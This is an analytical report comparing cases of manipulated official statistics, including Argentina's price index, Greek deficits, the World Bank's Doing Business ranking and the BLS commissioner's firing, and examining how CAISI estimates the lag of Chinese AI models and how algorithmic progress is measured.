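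The auditors interviewed 15 team members. Nine reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done it. These eight reported the irregularities in June 2020, after Djankov had left the Bank. Many had feared him. Machen and colleagues heard that he had told the team he had contacts in the Bank's ethics office and would learn of any complaint. Some short-term consultants could have lost the right to stay in the United States if he hadn't renewed their contracts.

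In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, had already said publicly that frequent changes of method had produced misleading movements in the ranking, particularly for Chile. He resigned within two weeks. The Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads of World Bank and IMF* argues that there may have been more to his accusations than he realised. But the 2020 corrections concerned only secretly altered scores, which are a separate problem from a flawed method.

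### Denials, and the IMF's decision

Georgieva was already head of the IMF when WilmerHale's findings came out on 16 September 2021. She replied the same day in a statement from the IMF (2021), saying that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" concerning her role. She denied having asked Djankov to get involved. The investigators' evidence that she took part in the changes was mostly circumstantial. It included the meeting on 18 October, the accounts of people who worked on the report, and a weekend visit to a manager's home, where she collected a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping to solve the problem. She said she had never visited that home before or since and couldn't recall why she hadn't had the report sent to her office.

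Djankov said he had not helped revise the 2018 report and had been in London for most of the time. E-mails and the Bank's door records contradicted him. He said he had no memory of a message that showed him approving the changes. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed about China's rank for a wish to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered any illegitimate change. They also stressed that they weren't accusing Chinese officials of impropriety, since many governments lobbied over their ranks.

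The IMF, which had censured Argentina over its inflation figures, now had to decide whether its own managing director had helped to falsify a ranking. Its executive board met eight times and questioned both Georgieva and WilmerHale's lawyers. On 11 October it announced that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*) and declared its full confidence in her. At a press briefing three days later, the IMF (2021) described this support as unanimous.

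The board's wording leaves open whether she did it. The board set a high standard of proof, as one might before dismissing somebody, and didn't say which of WilmerHale's findings it doubted. The directors represent member countries, including China and the United States, so they also had political reasons to keep or remove her. The Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of both institutions, treats the episode in *Annual Meetings wrap up* (2021) as a sign that geopolitics dominated that autumn's meetings. The Bank's inquiry into its own staff was still open when the board decided, according to MercoPress (2021).

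### Advice for sale

WilmerHale's lawyers described two ways in which the Bank's own interests threatened the ranking. Its capital campaign gave its leaders a reason to please China in 2017. The Bank also sold advice, some of it about how to do better in *Doing Business*. Saudi Arabia had several large contracts for such advice, and after the country's disappointing result in the 2019 edition, the Bank made greater efforts to link them to the ranking. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting that the advice would raise the country's score. A few months later he oversaw the report in which the score rose as he had predicted.

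China's advisory projects on the ranking came after the 2018 edition. Members of the ranking team said that colleagues who advised governments lobbied them to give those governments credit for reforms. The Bank had stopped letting the ranking team do such advisory work, but several employees thought the conflict of interest was unavoidable. If a country had paid for advice, even an honest rise in its rank would look bought.

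The United States used its influence openly. Alfaro and colleagues note that in March 2020 the Bank's president sent the US Treasury secretary a public letter promising an outside review of the ranking's tax-rate indicator. A congressional committee made clear that the promise was part of an agreement on American support for more capital for the Bank's private-lending arm. The review was defensible, since a ranking that rewards low taxes can encourage countries to cut them too far. Still, the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had tied money to a question of method, much as the Bank's leaders feared China would tie money to its rank.

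International status protected the index in some respects. China could complain for months, but it couldn't replace the head of the ranking team, as Argentina's government had done at INDEC. Kim said he told the Chinese officials, as he told every country that complained, to make reforms that would count. The data changed when the Bank's own managers wanted something from China. Eurostat was also outside the government it was checking, but its powers depended on rules that governments had agreed among themselves.

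The Bank also corrected itself much faster than Argentina did. It published corrected data six months after the staff complained and WilmerHale's findings nine months after that. By then, though, the false Chinese rank had been in print for almost four years.

### Business Ready

On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing *Doing Business*. Two weeks earlier Alfaro and colleagues had advised it to keep collecting the data but drop the overall ranking, which they thought invited interference. A panel had also advised dropping the ranking in 2013, but the Bank rejected the advice because the ranking attracted attention.

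The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It measures both the rules and companies' experience of them, and the Bank planned to extend it to 180 economies in 2026, according to Report.az's *World Bank evaluates Azerbaijan for first time under B-READY*. It gives scores by topic and has no overall ranking. The Bank publishes the detailed data and the material needed to recalculate the scores, and a public manual sets out rules for protecting the data from interference.

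Published data would have helped with some of the 2017 changes. Outsiders who saw the experts' anonymised answers could have asked why the Bank's figure for the time Chinese companies needed to comply with a rule was lower than the answers suggested. Publication would have helped less with the Chinese lending law, because the experts disagreed and either score could be defended. It also can't help if a government has already pressured the experts. Dropping the single rank removes the most tempting target, but a newspaper can easily average the topic scores into its own ranking.

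The Bank still lends to and advises many of the countries it scores, and governments, companies and civil society groups contributed to the new method. An international body that compiled an AI efficiency index would probably have comparable ties, because it would need money from its member states, and models and compute records from developers concentrated in a few of those states. A government that wanted a low figure could press for one without threatening anyone, by leaving its next funding contribution undecided until the custodian had chosen the tests.

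WilmerHale's lawyers suggested keeping the rankings inside the team until the report was final. Under such a rule, Kim's and Georgieva's offices wouldn't have known about the 85th place in time to act on it. The drawback is that fewer people can catch mistakes, and 103 of the 112 late changes had documented reasons. In December 2020 the Bank had planned a compromise for *Doing Business* in which it would still circulate drafts, but managers would approve every later change in writing, and everyone who had seen the draft would receive a list of the changes at least two weeks before publication. The Bank ended the ranking before publishing another edition under those rules.

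## The US government's measure of how far Chinese AI models lag

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, publishes an official estimate of how many months China's best models are behind America's. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, which also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nobody has shown that officials manipulated the estimate, but the government has a stake in the answer, as the World Bank did when it ranked countries that were also its shareholders. The estimate measures what models can do, not how much compute they needed, so it can't stand in for estimates of algorithmic progress.

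NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in September 2025, with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". But it isn't obvious what size of lag would suit the government best. A long lag suggests that the chip restrictions work, while a short one helps people who oppose slowing AI development at home, such as David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser. He put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026). Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, using the same number to argue the opposite, that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody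 had a clear answer.

### From test scores to months

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. On 1 May CAISI (2026) reported that the model was the most capable Chinese one so far and about eight months behind the best American models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks (sets of test tasks) in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

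CAISI described two of the nine as held out, meaning developers couldn't have trained their models on the answers. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

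$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit them. The method can compare models that took different tests, if the tests overlap enough, because solving 60% of a hard set indicates more ability than solving 60% of an easy one.

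CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. At these scores, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

The lag is the time since the best American models were at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI put DeepSeek's score at 800, plus or minus 28 points. If the American frontier climbed from around 800 to 1260 in those eight months, 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. That margin doesn't include the effect of choosing different tests, which is much larger.

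### How the choice of tests moves the result

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, by 1 to 5 percentage points. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Any overall gap between the two models therefore depends on how much each test counts.

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks that tested abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. The table applies other weightings to the published scores. It uses plain averages, which are simpler than CAISI's method but depend on the weights in the same way.

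| Tests and weights | Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All nine tests, equal weight for each domain | 7.7 |
| All nine tests, equal weight for each test | 4.8 |
| Without abstract reasoning, equal weight for each domain | 5.3 |
| Without the two held-out tests, equal weight for each domain | 4.0 |
| Only the two held-out tests | 16.5 |
| Only science and mathematics, equal weight for each domain | −1.6 |

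On science and mathematics alone, DeepSeek's model had caught up with an American model released in February. These subjects are a poor basis for an overall verdict, though, because every model compared scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests. Tests this easy can't distinguish the models well, and they pull the average gap toward zero.

The formula also gives each model a single ability, so Opus 4.6, with the higher score, should have the better chance on every task. That fits badly with the results, in which its rival is slightly ahead in mathematics and well behind in cyber. More generally, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that statisticians developed the standard tools for human exams. AI evaluations have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the distribution of the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.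 CAISI's 35 models are few by the standards of exam statistics, and one of its software tests alone has 489 problems.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. But on cyber tasks alone, it was about level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.

The test list had also changed since May. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Some of the fall in the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the new list and not from a better Chinese model. Changing the base year of a GDP series creates the same problem, and the usual remedy would work here too. CAISI could publish the lag on both lists.

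### Other estimates of the gap

CAISI also found that, on DeepSeek's own test results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper says that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Contrasting two months with eight therefore makes DeepSeek's position look bolder than it was. McGuire puts the American lead at about seven months and takes it as evidence that export controls work.

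Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from its results on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On a simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and had never led in cyber, so DeepSeek's lag there was probably longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models.

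Later in the year, the research group Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

| Estimate | Lag in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | About 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five domains |
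| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | About 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that DeepSeek chose |
| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the company's own judgement |
| AISI | 4 to 7 | Open-weight models, on cyber tasks only |
| CAISI, July | About 6 | GLM-5.2, on four domains |
| Mozilla, September | 3 to 6 | Open-weight models in general |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 |

CAISI's estimate of eight months is the longest lag in the table, but not by much. Most estimates of general ability from outside the government are within a few months of CAISI's, and CAISI's own figure fell in July. By contrast, Argentina's official inflation rate in early 2012 was less than half of the best-known private one. AISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks also matches CAISI's. The two institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but they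 used different tasks.

Some widely quoted figures are gaps in benchmark scores, not lags in time. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported it as the lowest gap on record. Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware reported scores on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and the Chinese models had slipped slightly as a result. The press in each country can therefore choose a figure that suits it without anyone falsifying one.

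### Private tests and a single price comparison

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst, just as they couldn't see which shops INDEC surveyed. CAISI has a good reason for keeping some tasks private. A developer can train a model on a public benchmark, or on web pages that discuss the answers, so that its score reflects memory as well as skill. But CAISI's own results contain little sign that DeepSeek had done this more than others. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, V4 Pro scored 74% and the smaller American model GPT-5.4 mini 73%. On PortBench they scored 44% and 41%. If memorised answers had lifted only DeepSeek's public score, V4 Pro should have dropped further than GPT-5.4 mini.

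CAISI's private tests may also be less private when it evaluates American models. It runs open-weight Chinese models on its own servers but sends its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company kept or used the questions.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't choose tests by their results. If so, it didn't run many tests and keep the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Outsiders have to take CAISI's word for this, since the announcement didn't point to a dated list. CAISI could still have predicted the results. In December 2025 it had already reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, trailed leading American models in cyber and software tasks but did well in mathematics, so someone drawing up the next list would have known which tests were likely to widen the gap.

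It is at least as plausible that CAISI changed the list for an innocent reason. All seven models had scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that CAISI used in December and left out of the main list in May. CAISI also made choices that helped Chinese developers. For the mathematics tests in its July evaluation, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

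The cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which performed equally well on short cyber tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

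CAISI's filter made a result like that impossible because it removed expensive American models before the comparison began. The filter is a reasonable way to test whether a customer could get similar work from a cheap American model, and GPT-5.4 mini's overall score of 749 was close to DeepSeek's 800. But with only one model to compare against, the result depends on one company's prices.

In May CAISI said it would release a fuller account of its method "in the near future". As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have done so. The July assessment has a one-page appendix on item response theory. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a later Chinese model, refers readers to earlier reports for the method. NIST has published a general study of statistical models for benchmarks by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026),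 but it isn't the promised account. Outsiders would need every model's result on every task to recalculate the eight-month lag, and CAISI's tables give only averages.

### Departures and missing results

CAISI's leadership changed twice while it was producing these figures. In April the government removed Collin Burns four days after he took charge, and in July his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, listed both departures in a letter to Lutnick in August. He also cited press reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and he was asking for explanations, not presenting findings.

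One of his complaints was that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for it to study the subject and publish as appropriate. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation included a chart showing that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese. The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the July assessment of GLM-5.2 had no such results.

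Khanna didn't accuse anyone of altering a score. But if the press reports about blocked assessments are right, CAISI may have measured lags that it hasn't published.

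## Which safeguards worked: the cases compared

Nobody has shown that anyone distorted CAISI's estimates, so only the older cases offer evidence of what repairs a false number. The table also includes two cases in which Argentina's government gained from its choice of method or date without publishing a false figure.

| Case | What the number triggered | Who distorted it | How | How it came to light | How long that took | What repaired it |
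|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, price index, 2007–2015 | Payments on inflation-linked bonds | A trade official and the staff he installed | New staff, secret changes of method | Ousted staff, provincial indices, online prices | Weeks for accusations, about a year for measurements | A new government and new managers, after IMF pressure |
| Argentina, GDP growth for 2013 | Payment on growth-linked securities | The government, by its reading of the contract | One fixed adjustment after a change of base year | Investors recalculated growth on the old series | Known at once, about eight years to a judgment | A London court enforced the 2005 rule |
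| Argentina, price index, 2026 | Payments on inflation-linked bonds | President Milei's government | Put off a newer basket | A minister announced it, consultancies estimated the effect | Days | Nothing yet |
| Greece, deficits of 1997–2003 | Euro entry, EU deficit procedure | Finance ministry and statistics office | Left out weapons and interest | A new government's audit, Eurostat's questions | Up to six years | Revisions in 2004, but false figures returned |
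| Greece, deficit of 2008 | EU deficit procedure | Accounting office and statistics office | False inputs, missing hospital bills | A new government's revision, then e-mails | Six to nine months | A new statistics office, EU visits and access to accounts |
| China, city air readings | Model-city awards, officials' scores | City environmental bureaus | Lowered readings | US embassy monitor, gaps at the threshold | About eight years | Automatic monitors, in part |
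| World Bank, *Doing Business* | Nothing by law, though lending plans drew on it | The Bank's own managers and staff | Changed countries' inputs | Employees reported it | Up to two years and eight months | Corrections, then the end of the ranking |

Manipulation was often easier to detect than to stop or to trace to the people responsible. Argentina's press accused the government of tampering within weeks, but the falsification continued for almost nine years. Outsiders could measure how wrong a number was, but identifying who had changed it usually required insiders or their emails.

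All these cases came to light, so the comparison is biased toward large or clumsy distortions and offers little evidence about what would catch a small, careful one. It is consistent with the earlier research summarised in *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022), which found that governments tamper more when an outside body sets them a hard target, when an election is near and when money is short. All three conditions held in Greece in 2009.

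### How strong the evidence is

The grades below describe the evidence for each safeguard. "Measured effect" means researchers estimated the effect by comparing places, times or people while allowing for other influences. "Before-and-after" means the figures improved once the safeguard was in place, but other things changed too. "Plausible only" means there is a good argument for the safeguard but no case that tests it properly.

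| Safeguard | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | Before-and-after, weak | Greece after 2010 |
| Protection from dismissal | Plausible only | Argentina in 2007, the United States in 2025 |
| Outside audit with access to sources | Before-and-after | Greece after 2010 |
| Parallel indices | Measured effect on detection, little sign of repair | Argentina, China |
| Published data and methods | Before-and-after, mixed with other changes | Argentina in 2014 and 2016 |
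| Automated collection | Measured effect | China from 2013 |
| Fines | Plausible only | Spain and Austria |
| Rules for revision fixed in advance | Plausible only, with one court case | Argentina's growth-linked securities |

### Legal independence

Greek deficit figures became reliable within months of the 2010 law that made the statistics office independent. But Eurostat gained access to government accounts in the same year and the office got a new head, so the law's effect can't be separated from the effects of those changes. Argentina's price index recovered under the same 1968 statute that had failed to protect it in 2007.

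Many countries have a good statistics law on paper. In *Social and political foundations and conditions for a robust statistical governance*, slides for the International Statistical Institute, Radermacher (2026) counts only nine of 80 economies without a statistics law that complies with the UN's principles. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all have a compliant law. The count is rough, since it relies on what national statistical authorities report about themselves and he made the charts with an AI tool. But because almost every country meets this standard, it can't do much to separate honest offices from dishonest ones.

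There are fewer measures of independence in practice. The Ibrahim Index of African Governance scores whether a statistical office can choose which data to collect, can publish them without clearance and has enough money to do both. According to a World Bank blog post, a quarter of African countries meet none of these conditions and only five meet more than half. Offices with higher scores also do better on the Bank's index of statistical performance. This is weak evidence that independence improves statistics, because the score includes funding, which would improve them even without independence. The World Bank concedes that the causal link is hard to study. It also warns that an office far removed from the ministries may lose influence, since governments can cut its budget and ignore its data.

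Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, predicted the GDP of 195 countries from satellite measurements of light at night and treated the gap between official and predicted GDP as possible manipulation. In their main results, the independence of the statistics office made no significant difference to the gap. With an alternative measure of light, more independent offices went with smaller gaps, but only among African countries whose official GDP looked too low.

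Neither result deserves much weight. The independence scores cover only Africa, and Briviba and colleagues call their findings correlational. The method also compares a country's total GDP with its average brightness, so a large country can appear to overstate its GDP just by being large. In the most extreme cases official GDP was about 20 times the prediction, too large a gap to be explained by falsification. There doesn't seem to be a convincing cross-country estimate yet of how independence affects the honesty of official figures.

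### Protection from dismissal

Argentina's false price figures began the month the government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the calculation. A rule protecting her post might have prevented this, or at least forced officials to act more openly. But no case in the table shows such a rule at work.

In the United States, a president fired the head of a statistics office, but its figures seem to have remained free of manipulation. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's main employment and inflation figures, reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut more than 250,000 from its earlier estimates (The Washington Times, 2025). President Donald Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claims that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the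 2024 election to help Kamala Harris and that the new numbers were "RIGGED" against him.

His evidence was that BLS had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in the year to March 2024 and by 112,000 in August and September 2024. BLS did make those revisions, but it published the larger one in August 2024, more than two months before the election, which makes it unlikely that BLS was trying to help Harris. Revisions are also routine. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* explains that firms have three months to send in their payroll data, and BLS updates its first estimate as late reports arrive. The cut to the May and June 2025 figures was unusually large, but 27 revisions since 1985 had been larger, up or down.

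The BLS commissioner doesn't produce the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing*. Bloom and colleagues say the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. Their paper is hardly neutral, since Groshen once ran BLS and McEntarfer commented on it, but news agencies reported the same.

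Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but the White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours earlier, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's firing. It had also reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. An agency falsifying figures for the White House would be unlikely to publish any of these.

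The two cases differ in whom the government removed. Bevacqua computed the index. McEntarfer led an agency of about 2,000 people whose only political appointee is the commissioner, according to Smith's *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. Her four-year term didn't protect her, but career staff kept producing the numbers and the Senate had a say in her successor. Those staff may soon have less protection, because the administration is reclassifying an estimated 50,000 federal employees. Unions say this will make them easier to fire, and Groshen told Mutikani she feared it would include statisticians.

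Several polls asked Americans about the data before and after the firing. The polling firm SSRS published its results in *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026). The research organisation NORC runs a similar series for the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* reports answers to a broader question about information from federal agencies.

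| Question | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust federal statistics | 53% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) | SSRS |
| High confidence in federal statistics | 27% (June 2025) | 20% (March 2026) | SSRS |
| Tend to trust federal statistics | 55% (June 2025) | 51% (September 2026) | American Statistical Association |
| Trust information from federal agencies | 18% (2024) | 11% (2026) | USAFacts |

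The SSRS declines are a little larger than chance would explain. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 4. But confidence in state governments fell by 5 points in the same polls and confidence in the federal government by 4, so part of the decline probably has nothing to do with BLS. The NORC decline isn't statistically significant. Only about 3% of the people NORC approached took part, according to the American Statistical Association (2026), and people who distrust official numbers may be less willing to answer surveys about them.

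Bloom and colleagues estimate that the firing cost the US economy about $19 billion, more than 25 times BLS's annual budget. An index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy rose by half in the week after the firing. They attributed about a sixth of that rise to the firing and used older research to convert that share into lost output. The estimate is fragile because attributing more of the rise to the firing gives $73 billion, and because a heavily reported firing raises a count of news articles whether or not any company changes its plans. The paper is not peer-reviewed.

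### Audits and parallel indices

Eurostat's many visits to Greece before 2010 failed to stop the misreporting, but its checks seem to have worked once it could see the accounts behind the figures. Greece's new statistics office and the lenders' scrutiny may explain part of the improvement. The IMF had no such access in Argentina. Its demands led to a better index in 2014, but outsiders still doubted it.

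Parallel measures were best at detecting manipulation. Provincial price indices in Argentina and satellite data in China let economists estimate how far official figures had been falsified. But Argentina's government kept publishing its false inflation figure for years after the provincial indices had exposed it.

China's central government responded to the US embassy's monitor by setting up its own national network. It had less reason to defend the old readings because city governments had produced them, whereas in Argentina the national government was responsible for the false index. A parallel index seems to get the official one corrected only if it reaches someone who wants the true figure and has power over the official index's custodian.

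Parallel indices can also stand in for an official one under repair, as the city of Buenos Aires's did for Argentina's bonds in 2016.

### Published data and automatic collection

INDEC won little trust in 2014, when it withheld data, and more in 2016, when it was open, but its management had changed too.

Publishing a statistic's method and data helps more against some kinds of manipulation than others. Aragão and Linsi studied Greece, Argentina and Brazil, where President Dilma Rousseff's government tried to lower its reported debt and deficit between 2012 and 2015. They found that governments rarely published a number they knew to be wrong. More often they chose a convenient guess when nobody knew the true figure, switched to a more favourable method, or changed the thing being measured, as Argentina did when it froze the prices of products with a large weight in its price index. Publishing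 the method and data would expose the guess and the switch, but it would do much less against a price freeze, because every published number would be correct.

Automatic collection has the best evidence, because economists measured how much reported pollution rose when Chinese cities switched to automatic monitors. But their estimate also includes the effects of the publication and checks that came with the monitors, and some cities later found ways around the monitors.

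The method also works only for things that an instrument can record. A sensor can measure dust, and software can collect prices from supermarket websites, but no instrument can measure whether a payment to a state-owned railway counts as government spending.

### Fines and rules fixed in advance

The EU's fines against Spain and Austria were small and punished negligence, so they don't show whether the threat of a fine deters deliberate fraud. Spain reported its own error five months after the power to fine came into force, but it might have done so without that threat. Argentina's government fined forecasters who contradicted it, so it matters who can impose fines.

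Only one example gives good support for rules on revising a series, the adjustment clause in Argentina's growth-linked securities. Investors who sued in London won because of the clause, while holders in New York got nothing, mostly because they hadn't met the conditions for suing. A rule therefore needs someone with a clear right to enforce it. There is no evidence yet on whether such rules prevent manipulation, and the Argentine government may have misjudged how a court would read this one.

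### Accurate figures that people distrust

Trust in a figure does not always match its accuracy. Eurostat accepted Greece's false 2008 deficit in April 2009, and governments and newspapers used China's false *Doing Business* rank for almost three years. Few outsiders trusted Argentina's 2014 index, although it was fairly close to private estimates.

People can distrust official statistics that nobody has manipulated. A 2014 study found that nearly one in three Americans distrusted official inflation data and that these people expected much higher inflation, according to Brookings' *Considering the source*. The unfounded accusation that BLS had made the president look bad also made it easier to suspect the agency of favoring him. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Trust in Numbers* reports that when the January 2026 jobs and inflation figures, published after the BLS firing, were better than expected,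 some observers suspected BLS of manipulating them for the White House, though there was no evidence of this.

People who use the data seem less affected. About 80% of Americans who have used federal statistics trust them, a share that has stayed fairly constant according to Brookings. Users may be better informed, or people who trust the data may be more likely to use them.

Official statistics can also become less accurate when everyone is honest, and protecting the commissioner's job would not prevent that. Lack of money forced BLS to collect fewer prices in 2025 and to stop publishing about 350 producer price indices. A government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October. Response rates to US household surveys fell by 2.5 percentage points a year between 2013 and 2023, according to the American Statistical Association.

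Credibility can take much longer to recover than accuracy. China's readings became more accurate when each city switched monitors. Almost ten years after the IMF lifted its censure of Argentina, IMF staff still cited the 2007–2015 falsification when they asked for an updated basket.

### Does it take a change of government?

A sceptic could say that safeguards matter little and that an index recovers only when the government that falsified it loses power. Argentina's price index best supports this view. The IMF pressed for years, but the index recovered fully only under a new president. In Greece, too, new governments exposed the false figures in both 2004 and 2009.

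But the party that won the 2004 Greek election was still in office when officials falsified the 2008 deficit. The next government then ordered the statistics office to add more hospital debt to that year than a survey supported. A new government has good reason to expose its predecessor's falsified figures, but its own may also be false.

The other cases fit the sceptical view less well. China's readings improved without a change of regime, because the central government took control of the data away from the cities. At the World Bank, the board hired outside lawyers to investigate, although staff had spoken up only after the manager many of them feared had left. Even in Argentina, the 2014 index was much better than the old one, although the government that had falsified the old one was still in power.

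In these cases, official statistics were repaired when somebody with authority over the custodian wanted the true number. That was often a new government, but sometimes a central government, a board or a court. Institutional safeguards seem to matter more for whether the repair lasts. Greek governments have kept the deficit method since 2010, even though leading politicians accused the statistics office of inflating the figures. Argentina restored its price index without passing a law to protect it, and ten years later a president could still postpone the index's new basket.

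## How an AI efficiency index could be distorted and protected

In Argentina, outsiders could compare the false inflation index with figures from years when it was not manipulated. An AI efficiency index would start without such a record. Published estimates of algorithmic progress use several methods and range from about 1x a year, which means almost no progress, to 60x.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

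Later researchers usually compare their results with *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach the same performance fell in pre-training, the main training run. It halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7x reduction per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Models with newer methods usually also had more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from the methods.

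Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, using a formula close to CAISI's. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability and $F$ its training compute. The slope $k$ measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and $b$ represents the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$.

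Estimating $k$ required groups of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. The paper found enough data for only three groups, all generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so progress was $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6x a year.

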